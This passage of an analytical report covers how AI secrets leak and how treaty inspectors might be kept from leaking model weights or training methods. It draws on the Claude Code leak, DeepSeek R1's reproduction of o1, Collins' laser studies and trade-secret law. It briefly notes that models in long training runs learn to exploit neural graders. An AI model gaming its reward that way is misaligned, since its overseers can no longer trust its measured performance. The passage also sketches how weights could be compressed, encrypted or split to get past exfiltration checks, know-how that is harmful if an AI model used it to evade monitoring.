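Anthropic withdrew the version and sent GitHub takedown notices under American copyright law to have copies removed. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, or project folders. The notices were too broad and also covered legitimate copies of material that Anthropic itself had made public. Anthropic withdrew most of the notices within hours, according to NCT, which cites the technology site TechCrunch. *Inside Claude Code* says that programmers had already copied the project more than 40,000 times through GitHub.

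Other programmers wrote their own versions. The best known, Claw Code, reportedly gained more than 100,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval, within two days. Its supporters called it a clean-room rewrite, meaning that programmers work from a description of what the software does, without copying the original code. Copyright covers a program's code but not how it works, so a takedown notice has little force against a genuine rewrite.

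Readers of the code also learned of unreleased features called Kairos and autoDream, and of decoy tools meant to spoil the data of rivals who train their own models on Claude Code's output. A decoy presumably works less well once rivals know to look for it. Removing every copy of the code wouldn't have restored the decoys' value.

Still, a patient engineer could already have worked out parts of the program without the source map, because Anthropic had been shipping the scrambled code to customers all along.

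### When a copy can still be stopped

| Leak | What left | Through whom | Could the owner have noticed the copying? | Attempted recovery | What stayed usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Probably someone with approved access | The approved download, but not the copy made from it | Copyright notices | All four models |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | A customer's employee | The delivery, but not the copy made from it | Apparently none | The model, and the fact that it came from Llama 2 |
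| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Contents of staff discussions | An outside hacker | Yes, as an intrusion | None reported | Whatever the hacker understood |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Design documents | An engineer with authorised access | Yes, Google had logged it | A signed promise to delete, then seizure | Ding's knowledge, and any copy the FBI missed |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Anthropic's own release | Before release, yes; afterwards it looked like normal use | Withdrawal and takedown notices | Copies, rewrites and ideas |

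Artifacts are safer than ideas because a thief has to copy them, and the owner can block or log the copying. If the copy is still in known hands, a court or the police may be able to have it deleted. But owners cannot always recover a leaked artifact, and the LLaMA weights are as impossible to recall as anything said in OpenAI's forum.

That last chance can disappear within hours, as it did with Claude Code, or remain for more than a year, as it did with Ding's files. How long it remains depends on whether the holder wants to publish. A government that had secretly obtained a rival's weights would have strong reasons to keep them secret. The host would then face a single copy held by a foreign state, which no police force could search for.

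Even a cooperative holder can't easily prove that a file is gone. Ding's affidavit was worthless because Google had no way to check it when he signed it. A host can be much more confident that a copy is gone if it has only ever been on a machine in the host's own building, with no outside connection, and the host can wipe or destroy the storage.

Deletion doesn't help with an idea that somebody has already understood, so any legal remedy has to limit what that person does with it.

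### Giving an inspector access to weights

An inspector may have good reason to ask for access to a model's weights, for example to test the model or to confirm that it is the one the host declared. Meta and Mistral lost control of their models when they sent the files to other people's computers. The host should therefore keep the weights on its own machines and let the inspector run agreed tests there, much as METR used a model through OpenAI's interface without holding a copy.

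Logging the inspector's activity can prevent a leak only if somebody acts on the log in time. Google's records of Ding's uploads were useful at his trial but didn't stop the uploads. An inspection might last a few days, so the system would have to cut the connection automatically when something unusual happened.

Ding's use of Apple Notes also suggests that the system should measure how much data leaves. An inspector who wanted to steal weights could compress them, encrypt them or split them into innocent-looking pieces, and software that searches for a known file might miss all of these. The limit on outgoing data that RAND recommends for weights would work whatever the format, but even a limit of one megabyte a day would let out the text of Ding's 14,000 pages in about six weeks.

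If a treaty required the inspector to have a separate copy, perhaps to compare with the host's model a year later, the two sides could lock it in a sealed machine at the host's site, as nuclear inspectors do with sensitive drawings. Either side could then see whether the other had opened the machine. If several inspectors held copies, a watermark might also reveal whose copy had leaked, but the host could not look for the mark if a state kept the stolen model to itself.

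These measures protect the weights as a file, but not what an inspector can learn by examining them, such as the architecture or the fact that one model began as a copy of another. If the test allows it, a closed system like Shavit's trusted cluster can keep the inspector from seeing the weights at all.

The inspector's account should also give access only to the machine that holds the model. At OpenAI, a hacker who could read the staff forum reportedly couldn't reach the models because they were on separate systems. A host would need the same separation in the other direction, so that an inspector with permission to test a model can't also read its engineers' messages about how they trained it.

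## How rivals learned to build reasoning models

A company can also give away part of an idea by launching a product that uses it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and released an early version called o1-preview. OpenAI kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics, and published a description of how it was trained.

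To build something like o1, a rival needs to know that the approach works, a recipe for it, and the skill to carry it out. OpenAI's announcement supplied only the first of these. How quickly rivals managed the rest gives some idea of what an inspector could give away by describing a method back home.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning. Two charts show the model's score rising smoothly as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and as it gave the model more time to think about each question. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question American exam for very good high-school mathematicians, o1 got 74 percent right with one attempt per question, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 12 percent. The announcement doesn't describe the practice questions, how OpenAI scored the model's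 attempts at them, or any of the settings.

Competitors could still learn a lot from this. A laboratory has many research directions to choose from, and most fail. After 12 September, competitors knew that this one had succeeded and that more computing power would improve the results.

OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw text, although the announcement included a few raw samples from o1-preview. It gave several reasons for hiding the text, including "competitive advantage". The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that developers had to pay for the hidden text without seeing it.

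The raw reasoning was worth hiding because a rival could have trained its own model on it, which engineers call distillation. A reader can learn the general style from a few samples, but distillation usually takes thousands, so a large collection of samples is an artifact. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

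### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without studying solutions written by people. DeepSeek started from an existing model with 671 billion weights and repeated three steps:

- The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. It had to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each in a marked place.
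- A program checked the answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did the correct layout.
- The training software compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. It then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each push depends on

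A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and ignore the reward for layout. If four attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no attempt stands out, and the model learns nothing from that question.

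DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's average AIME score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent with one attempt per question, and reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The first version of the paper gave 71.0 percent instead of 77.9 for single attempts, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) uses that earlier figure. Each company tested its own model, so a gap of a few points between R1-Zero and o1 is weak evidence that either is better.

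During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer. It began to go back over doubtful steps, which nobody had taught it to do, and to try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* also gives details that a host would normally want to keep from an inspector. For example, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and the score jumped. It chose not to use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such graders. That warning by itself might save a rival weeks of failed experiments. DeepSeek also found that the limit on how much one step may change the model must be neither too low nor too high.

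R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, starting with a few thousand readable examples and adding a reward for keeping to one language.

It is unclear how much DeepSeek learned from o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the formula for comparing attempts. Many researchers already knew that models do better when they write out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer. Other companies were also close to building reasoning models. Amodei told the CFR audience in March 2025 that OpenAI had produced this kind of model first, but that Anthropic had since made its own innovations.

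### What others could do with the recipe

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data or training code, so other researchers had to rebuild them from DeepSeek's paper. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues tried the method on a model with three billion weights, using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to test combinations and check its results, and Pan put the cost at under $30. The same month, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

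Pan's group confirmed that the idea works on a small scale, but did not show that anyone could now match DeepSeek. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University came closer to testing that. Using only DeepSeek's published method, they trained a model with 32 billion weights that scored 30 percent on the AIME, less than two-thirds of the 47 percent DeepSeek had reported for the same starting model.

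By March 2025 the team had reached 50 percent with half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they published the changes responsible under the name DAPO. One change was to skip any question on which all the attempts were right or all were wrong. That rule is easy to state and takes a few lines of code, but the team only learned they needed it by running the training and studying what went wrong.

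### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

The ByteDance result supports the most serious objection to worrying about inspectors, which is that much of what makes a method work is tacit knowledge. If that knowledge stays with the people who use the method, an inspector's description of the method may be of little use in the inspector's home country.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) gives the classic evidence. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In 1971 Collins, a British sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five in North America.

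Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or repeatedly telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked in one. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to run and gave up. The parts were not expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

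Some of the missing knowledge was simple once somebody pointed it out. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a heavy capacitor that a builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench, which would make the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, and couldn't do it. A group elsewhere in Britain built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American group built one with aluminium banister rail.

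A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), found a much longer delay. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how well sapphire keeps vibrating. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing a bomb. They argue that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had the documents.

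They summarised the case in the newspaper The Independent. Many physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

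### What a visitor picks up

According to *Collins*, an online summary of his work, he added in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody built the laser with help only from a "middle man", someone who passed on information but had not built one. For a host, this is the most reassuring of these findings, because an inspector who reports to engineers at home is usually a middle man too.

But visits also spread the skill. A government could choose an inspector who has trained large models and would notice more than a diplomat. Collins reports that a Canadian expert looked at another laboratory's laser and saw that it worked because of a property of its transformer. People thought that property unimportant at the time, so an expert visitor may learn something that the host hasn't recognised as a secret.

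Nobody reported an outright refusal from the laser builders, but some laboratories showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions truthfully without volunteering anything. Collins thought etiquette probably let visitors remember what they saw but not photograph it. A treaty inspector is less likely than a visiting colleague to accept incomplete answers.

The objection is weaker for software than for lasers. A laser built from a correct diagram may fail because of where a wire runs, but a copy of a training program contains every instruction in the original, including those whose importance nobody noticed. The copy will usually behave much the same on similar machines. Tacit knowledge therefore protects an AI developer best when an inspector has only heard about or glimpsed the method, and much less if the code gets out too.

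As with centrifuges, it also protects the host less from a strong rival than from a beginner. DeepSeek already knew how to train very large models, and Amodei told the CFR audience that it was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies.

### Amodei on know-how

In the spring of 2025, Amodei warned about secrets that were worth a hundred million dollars but only a few lines long. That August, John Collison, the host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, asked him about the remark and how an AI company keeps its lead. Amodei answered that some secrets are like that, but that as the field matures, more depends on "know-how and ability to build complex objects". He thought that a simple change to a model's architecture tends to become known before long, often because someone else discovers it independently, and that methods that are hard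 to implement belong to a group of people and are harder to leak.

This is more cautious than saying that the real secrets are in the engineering. Amodei added that "there's still leakage" and that Anthropic compartmentalises sensitive information. He was also explaining why a commercial lead can last, whereas in March he wanted government help against spies.

The laser study partly supports him on rediscovery. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. But Collins says the simpler version, which looked obvious afterwards, had apparently not occurred to either of them. A simple idea can stay secret for a long time if nobody else thinks to try it, and an inspector could reveal it in one sentence.

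### Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

A government that receives a short description of a method could have AI agents write the code. If the agents can do that well, the inspector no longer needs to be an engineer.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability. It asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference without using the original researchers' code. Each agent had to write a program that carried out the experiments. The testers ran that program on a fresh machine, and an AI judge marked it against a checklist. The checklists for the 20 papers had 8,316 items in total.

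The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6 percent. On an easier version of the test, which graded whether the code looked right but not whether it produced the results, o1 scored 43.4 percent. The agents were better at writing plausible code than at getting an experiment to work, which the laser builders also struggled to do.

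The papers alone were not enough even for this test, so Starace and colleagues added clarifications from the original researchers to each one. An inspector would remember much less than a full paper contains, and nobody at the host would answer follow-up questions.

These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and later ones are far better at long programming tasks. The test was also harder than a rival's job in one respect, because the agents started with an empty folder, while a company that already trains large models has working code and only needs to add the new technique. The rule about skipping uninformative questions would be a small change to that code.

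Agents can also take over some of the trial and error. In Collins's study, a laboratory that didn't know why its laser had failed had to telephone or visit another laboratory. An agent that doesn't know the right setting can try fifty on a small model and compare the scores. This works less well for problems that appear only in very large training runs, because each attempt ties up thousands of chips. Agents will probably be slowest to replace the tacit knowledge needed to keep such runs going.

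Companies that give engineering work to agents may make their know-how easier to steal. An experienced engineer can remember which settings cause trouble, but an agent needs that information in its instructions or in a file it can search. An inspector who reviews such files could read what used to be something only the engineer knew.

### What a six-month lead is worth

An inspector who learns a method does less harm if rivals are about to find it anyway. With o1, for example, an inspector who learned the whole method on launch day could have saved DeepSeek at most 130 days. The saving would probably have been smaller, because DeepSeek let the public try an early version of R1 in November.

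Such a head start can be roughly measured in extra computing. Suppose a host's secret methods put it six months ahead of published research, while a rival that has made some discoveries of its own trails the host by four months, close to the gap between o1 and R1. Suppose also that methods improve threefold a year, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for 2012 to 2023. A rival n months behind needs 3^(n/12) times as much computing as the host for the same result.

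If the host spends $1 billion on a training run, someone using only published methods would need about $1.73 billion to match it, and the rival would need $1.44 billion. Learning everything the host knows would save the rival about $440 million on that run. This is less than the $730 million implied by the six-month lead because the rival has already closed part of the gap by itself. At the fourfold yearly rate that Amodei gave, the rival would save about $590 million.

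The saving shrinks if the inspector sees only older material, or if the rival needs time to make the methods work. If the material is d months old and the rival needs m months to put it to use, the rival gains

4 − d − m

months, or nothing if the result is negative. The table uses the threefold rate.

| Age of what the inspector sees | Time the rival needs to make it work | Months gained | Saving on the run |
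|---|---|---|---|
| New | None | 4 | $440 million |
| New | 1 month | 3 | $320 million |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 | $200 million |
| 3 months | 1 month | 0 | None |

Tacit knowledge increases m, while good AI agents reduce it. If agents cut m from a month to a week, the host would have to withhold its code for about three weeks longer to be equally safe. The same calculation applies to a cooling-off period that keeps former inspectors out of rival laboratories, provided they also disclose nothing during that period.

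A three-month delay would be awkward for a treaty because a large training run can finish sooner than that. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model in about 21 days. Inspectors would need other evidence during the delay, such as snapshot hashes or a chip count.

The calculation also assumes that progress is steady and that every secret loses value at the same rate, and the four-month gap comes from a single case. A host could reasonably show inspectors three-month-old code if it contains only tricks that other laboratories are likely to find soon. It should be more careful with an unusual method that nobody else seems to be pursuing, because that method may still be valuable years later. But the host can't easily tell in advance which of its ideas will stay valuable that long.

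## Court cases on secrets held in memory

American courts have been hearing cases about secrets in people's heads for more than a century. They can't remove an idea from anyone's memory, so they try to control what the person does with it. This is already difficult with a former employee living under the same law, and it would be much harder with an inspector sent by a foreign state.

### Why nobody can take an idea back

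Someone who has learned an idea has no copy to return. In 1911, a New York court ruled that it had no power to make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory." Murphy (2023) quotes the ruling in *Can't Get It out of My Head*, a study of American law on remembered secrets.

Using an idea also leaves little trace. A rival that borrows a learning-rate schedule only has to change a few numbers in its own training code. To prove the borrowing, the host would have to read that code, which the rival would also want to keep secret. Some borrowed knowledge wouldn't appear in the code at all. For example, if an inspector reports that an approach failed, engineers at home don't try it.

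People soon mix a new idea with what they already knew. An expert inspector arrives with years of experience, and a few months later may not know which parts of a research plan came from the visit. A judge who ordered the inspector to stop using the host's ideas would have trouble saying what the order covered.

Later use of a remembered secret can also look like independent discovery, which is legal. Laboratories often arrive at the same method separately, so finding it in a rival's code proves little. Murphy's categories of remembered information include ideas that people mistakenly believe are their own, and such people would sincerely deny borrowing them. *Total Recall*, the law firm Steptoe's guide to remembered secrets, recommends keeping records of where a company's work came from. Such records help an honest company defend itself, but a state that wanted to hide its use of an inspector's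 report could fake them.

### Fifty customers known by heart

The Supreme Court of Washington held in *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999) that a memorised secret can still be a trade secret. In August 1993 three salesmen left a Seattle insurance agency for a competitor and asked the agency's customers to move their policies. The trial judge found that the agency's customer lists were trade secrets and that all three men had misused them.

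One of them, Darwin Rieck, testified that he knew his fifty largest customers well enough to need no papers. The judge awarded the agency nothing for those fifty. Rieck owed $5,969.50, half the commissions on his other customers. His colleague Jerry Kiser owed $73,306 for essentially the same conduct.

The Supreme Court rejected this distinction. It held that a secret formula or customer list doesn't stop being a trade secret because an employee has memorised it. Employees may still use the general knowledge and skill they gained in a job. The court upheld an order to recalculate the damages with the fifty customers included. It acknowledged that some other states disagreed. Georgia, for example, protected customer lists only in tangible form.

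The agency easily proved that Rieck had used its secrets, because he had written to its customers on his new employer's letterhead. It could also count the customers who left, and the judge could use market prices because insurance agencies regularly buy customer accounts from each other. The owner of a training trick would not have such letters or a market price to rely on.

Murphy thinks courts should be slower to punish people for what they remember. American trade-secret statutes generally require that the person knew, or had reason to know, that the information was obtained through wrongdoing or under a duty of secrecy. He argues that many people who remember a secret lack that knowledge, for instance because they have forgotten where they learned it. On this view, an inspector who deliberately memorised a schedule would still be liable, but one who absorbed it in passing might not be,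 although the host would lose just as much.

### Kept out of a job for five months

In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a court had to decide how to handle secrets that no one had yet misused. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which brought in more than $500 million a year. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, which made the sports drink Gatorade. According to the appeal court's opinion, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Redmond knew PepsiCo's pricing plans for 1995 and the markets where it planned extra spending against competitors.

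PepsiCo argued that Redmond could not help relying on what he knew when he made decisions for Gatorade. It didn't accuse Quaker of stealing a recipe or a list of distributors. Redmond replied that he had signed an agreement not to disclose other companies' secrets, and promised to consult Quaker's lawyers if a decision might involve PepsiCo's information.

The trial judge didn't trust these assurances, partly because Redmond had told PepsiCo that he was still considering an offer he had already accepted. The judge also pointed out that the only practical check on whether Redmond was using the secrets would be his own word.

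The appeal court agreed that a company can win by showing that someone's new job will inevitably lead them to rely on its secrets. It cited an earlier judgment that an employee would have difficulty keeping a former employer's techniques out of his work even "assuming the best of good faith". But it kept the rule that taking a similar job at a competitor is not enough by itself.

The court upheld a December 1994 order that barred Redmond from starting the job through May 1995, about five and a half months. The order also permanently barred him from using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets.

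The temporary ban was much easier to enforce than the permanent one, because PepsiCo could find out whether Redmond had started work, but nobody could tell what he was thinking in a pricing meeting. The court didn't explain in its opinion why the temporary ban ended in May. By then, though, competitors could see part of PepsiCo's plan for 1995 in the shops, so Redmond's knowledge was probably worth less.

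The ruling was controversial because it restricted where a person could work. *The Doctrine of Inevitable Disclosure*, a law review note, describes such an order as a non-compete agreement that a court writes for an employee who never signed one.

Federal law is more cautious. The US Congress' *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue in federal court. The National Law Review's *First Federal Civil Trade Secrets Law Is Now Effective* explains that a court acting under the Act can't bar a person outright from taking a job. Its order must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows, and can't conflict with state laws that protect the right to practise a lawful profession.

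Redmond's misleading statements might have counted as evidence of threatened misuse, but a court applying the federal act could only have restricted his duties, for example by keeping him away from pricing for a few months. Companies can also sue under state law, and some states still allow temporary bans like his.

### Remedies for files and for ideas

European law offers remedies for both kinds of secret. Under Article 12 of the Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a court can order an infringer to destroy documents and electronic files that contain the secret, or to hand them to the owner. It can also forbid the infringer to use or disclose the secret.

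If the court sets a time limit on the ban, Article 13 requires the ban to last long enough to remove any commercial advantage the infringer could have gained. For a training method, the length would depend on how long the method stays useful. The ban must end on request if the secret becomes public through no fault of the person under the order.

A court can also order the recall or destruction of infringing goods, which the directive defines as goods that benefit significantly from the stolen secret. A model trained with a stolen method might qualify, although it's unclear whether a court would treat a model as "goods". The secret's owner would first have to prove that the model was trained with the method.

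| Remedy | Against someone with stolen weights | Against someone who remembers an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying or returning files | Works if the court finds every copy | Removes written notes but not the memory |
| Ban on use or disclosure | Easier to check, because the model may be recognisable | Hard to check without access to the person's work |
| Temporary ban on a job | Little help, because the person can send the files to others | Delays use if the person also stays silent |
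| Damages | Compensate the owner if it can prove the theft and the loss | The same, but use and loss are harder to prove |

Damages under Article 14 can reflect the owner's lost profits and the infringer's unfair gains, or at least the fee the infringer would have paid for a licence. They apply only to an infringer who knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful. Someone who innocently received a stolen secret may be able to pay compensation instead of accepting a ban.

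Some companies agree in advance to a residuals clause, which the law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) describes as letting each side use general information that its staff retain in unaided memory, despite any duty of confidentiality. Supporters argue that people who work with many partners can't reliably distinguish between what they learned from one partner and what they already knew.

Residuals clauses usually exclude written and recorded material, according to Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs Feedback Licenses* (2025). The paper also warns of misunderstandings about what "unaided memory" means and where it overlaps with trade secrets. A sample clause from another law firm, Venable (2018), lets the recipient use remembered information for any purpose but generally bars it from disclosing the other side's confidential information.

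A residuals clause therefore protects artifacts but gives away many ideas. If an AI treaty included one, a state's laboratories could use what its inspectors remembered, so a host with valuable methods should refuse it. But a ban on using anything learned during inspections would make it hard for an inspector to work in AI again, and few experts would accept that. The treaty could instead let inspectors use general skills and forbid them only from using specific methods the host names. The list would have to be kept from the inspectors' governments, because it would show them which methods the host valued most.

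### When a government learns the secret

A company can also lose a secret by giving it to a government. The US Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) involved a pesticide maker that had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a product in the United States. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data.

A 1978 law allowed the EPA to use one company's data when judging a competitor's application. Data on new ingredients were protected from this use for ten years. For other data, the competitor had to offer payment during the first fifteen years. The law also opened most health and safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without the compensation that the Constitution requires. A trial court agreed and stopped the EPA from applying the disputed rules.

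The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Monsanto did not lose its rights merely by submitting data to the EPA, but disclosing the data to others or letting others use them would end those rights. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data itself, because the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. The same reasoning fits a training method, which its inventor can still use after a rival learns it.

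Whether the government owed compensation depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before 22 October 1972 the pesticide law contained no promise of secrecy for the data, so disclosing or using them would not be a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978 the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking.
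- After that date Monsanto knew the new rules when it submitted data, so the EPA could follow them without paying compensation.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She thought Monsanto had good reason to expect secrecy because another federal law already made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority.

The Court set aside the order against the EPA and held that Monsanto's remedy for any taking was to claim compensation from the government, after first using the pesticide law's arbitration procedure where it applied. The Court awarded no money because nobody had yet established a loss.

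An AI company should therefore want a clear promise of confidentiality before inspectors arrive. The Court noted that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A written duty could be useful even if the company can't enforce it against the inspector, because it might preserve the company's rights against another company that later obtains the secret.

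It's uncertain whether an American AI company could claim compensation after a treaty inspection. In its reasoning about the later data, the Court relied partly on Monsanto's choice to submit them in return for permission to sell pesticides. A company that had to admit inspectors would have less choice. Even if the company won, its own government would pay the compensation, and the inspector's government would still have the idea.

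### Inspectors whom the host can't sue

Treaties commonly give inspectors immunity for their official acts, so that a host can't obstruct them with arrests and lawsuits. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, gives them immunities similar to those of diplomats. Its inspectors work for an international organisation, whose head can waive their immunity. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the organisation. The organisation accepts no liability for leaks by its staff.

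An AI inspector employed directly by a rival state would be even harder to hold responsible, because the government that could waive the inspector's immunity would be the one that had received the secret. Once the inspector was home, a foreign court could still issue an order but would have no practical way to enforce it.

The orders in the Redmond and Nowogroski cases depended on courts with power over both the people and their new employers. If Redmond had started work early, a judge could have punished him and Quaker. But a foreign ministry would generally be immune from lawsuits in the host country's courts over acts of government.

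### What a treaty could add

Choosing inspectors carefully is the most useful of these measures because it takes effect before anyone learns a secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject proposed inspectors, and an AI treaty could do the same. The parties could also choose inspectors from countries without large AI companies and exclude anyone who recently worked for a competitor.

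Letting a host refuse inspectors would reduce the risk of one reporting straight to a rival laboratory, but a neutral inspector could still sell an idea. Many of the people who understand AI training well enough to detect sophisticated cheating have worked for the companies that a host would want to exclude. A host could also reject every competent inspector, so the treaty would have to limit how many the host could refuse.

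The multi-year job ban that Harack and colleagues propose could help after the inspection. Like the order against Redmond, it is practical because other people can check where someone works. An international inspectorate could also hold back part of an inspector's pay until the ban ended, which would give it some control without going to court.

A job ban delays harm only if the inspector also keeps quiet. Redmond might have had to work at Quaker to use his knowledge in many small decisions, but an inspector could describe a training trick over dinner.

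Each state could also make it a crime for its inspectors to pass on secrets, as American law already does for federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority. That might deter an inspector who wanted to sell an idea privately, but not one acting on government orders, because the same government would decide whether to prosecute.

State liability would hold the inspector's government responsible instead of the inspector. If the government misused a secret, it would owe the host compensation, perhaps from money it had deposited with a neutral body before inspections began. An international panel could decide the claims. Misuse would be hard to prove, since the government could say that its researchers had discovered the method themselves.

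Suppose the stolen method would save a rival $320 million on one training run, as in the earlier example with a three-month gain, and the host has a probability p of proving the theft. If money were the government's only concern, the compensation would have to exceed

$320 million / p

to make the theft unprofitable. With an even chance of proof, that is $640 million. If the host could prove only one theft in twenty, it rises to $6.4 billion. Few governments would accept such a large liability when a panel might mistake independent discovery for theft.

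The treaty could make proof easier by requiring the accused government to show how its researchers developed the method. The panel would then need to see that government's research records, including ideas unrelated to the dispute, and the government would have reason to fear that the panel might leak them.

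## AI inspectors that can be erased

Legal remedies against inspectors are weak because people keep what they have learned. Some researchers therefore propose giving part of the inspector's job to an AI system. The system could read the host's secret and report a short result, and its operators would then erase its memory. The idea has roots in the economics of selling information, where buyers and sellers face a similar problem.

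### The disclosure paradox

An inventor who wants to sell a design usually has to show it to the buyer first. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that the buyer can't tell what the information is worth without having it, and a buyer who has it no longer needs to pay. An inventor who expects this may refuse to show the design, which prevents a sale that would have helped both sides.

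The paradox would disappear if the seller could control how the buyer used the information. Arrow doubted that any law could give the seller complete control, because using information tends to reveal it and employees carry it from firm to firm.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant, and that the buyer's real doubt is whether the seller has it and will disclose it reliably. A treaty inspector has much the same doubt about a host. The inspector knows to find out whether the host broke the rules, but can't take the host's word for it.

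The inspector's problem is easier than the buyer's in one respect. A buyer eventually wants the invention itself, but an inspector acting in good faith needs only a verdict, so the secret never has to reach the inspector's government.

### Buyers that forget

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tried to avoid the paradox in a simulated market. The buyers were language models, each with a question to answer and a budget for buying passages from 725 research papers. Sellers offered whole passages with prices, so a buyer could read a passage before deciding whether to pay for it. The software then erased every passage the buyer had rejected.

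Forgetting is simple for a language model because reading doesn't change its weights. The text sits in temporary memory, and clearing that memory returns the model to its earlier state.

The models chose better when they could read passages before buying them. Each question had one passage known to contain the answer. GPT-4 bought that passage and nothing else 17 percent more often when it could read the text than when it saw only the paper and section titles. The gain was 18 percent for Meta's Llama 2 and 5 percent for the older GPT-3.5.

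The choices also depended on the order of the passages. Llama 2, for instance, favoured whichever came last. An AI inspector with this weakness might reach a different verdict if the host loaded its files in a different order. Newer models may be less prone to this, but treaty parties would have to test for it.

The simulated sellers could rely on the erasure because Rahaman and colleagues had built it into the market. A real seller would want proof.

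### Bargaining inside an enclave

In *NDAI Agreements* (a blend of AI and NDA, or non-disclosure agreement), Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose to supply that proof with a secure enclave. This is a hardware-protected area of a computer that can run agreed code on data the computer's operator can't read. An enclave can also issue a signed statement of which program it is running, so each side can check remotely that nobody has swapped the program.

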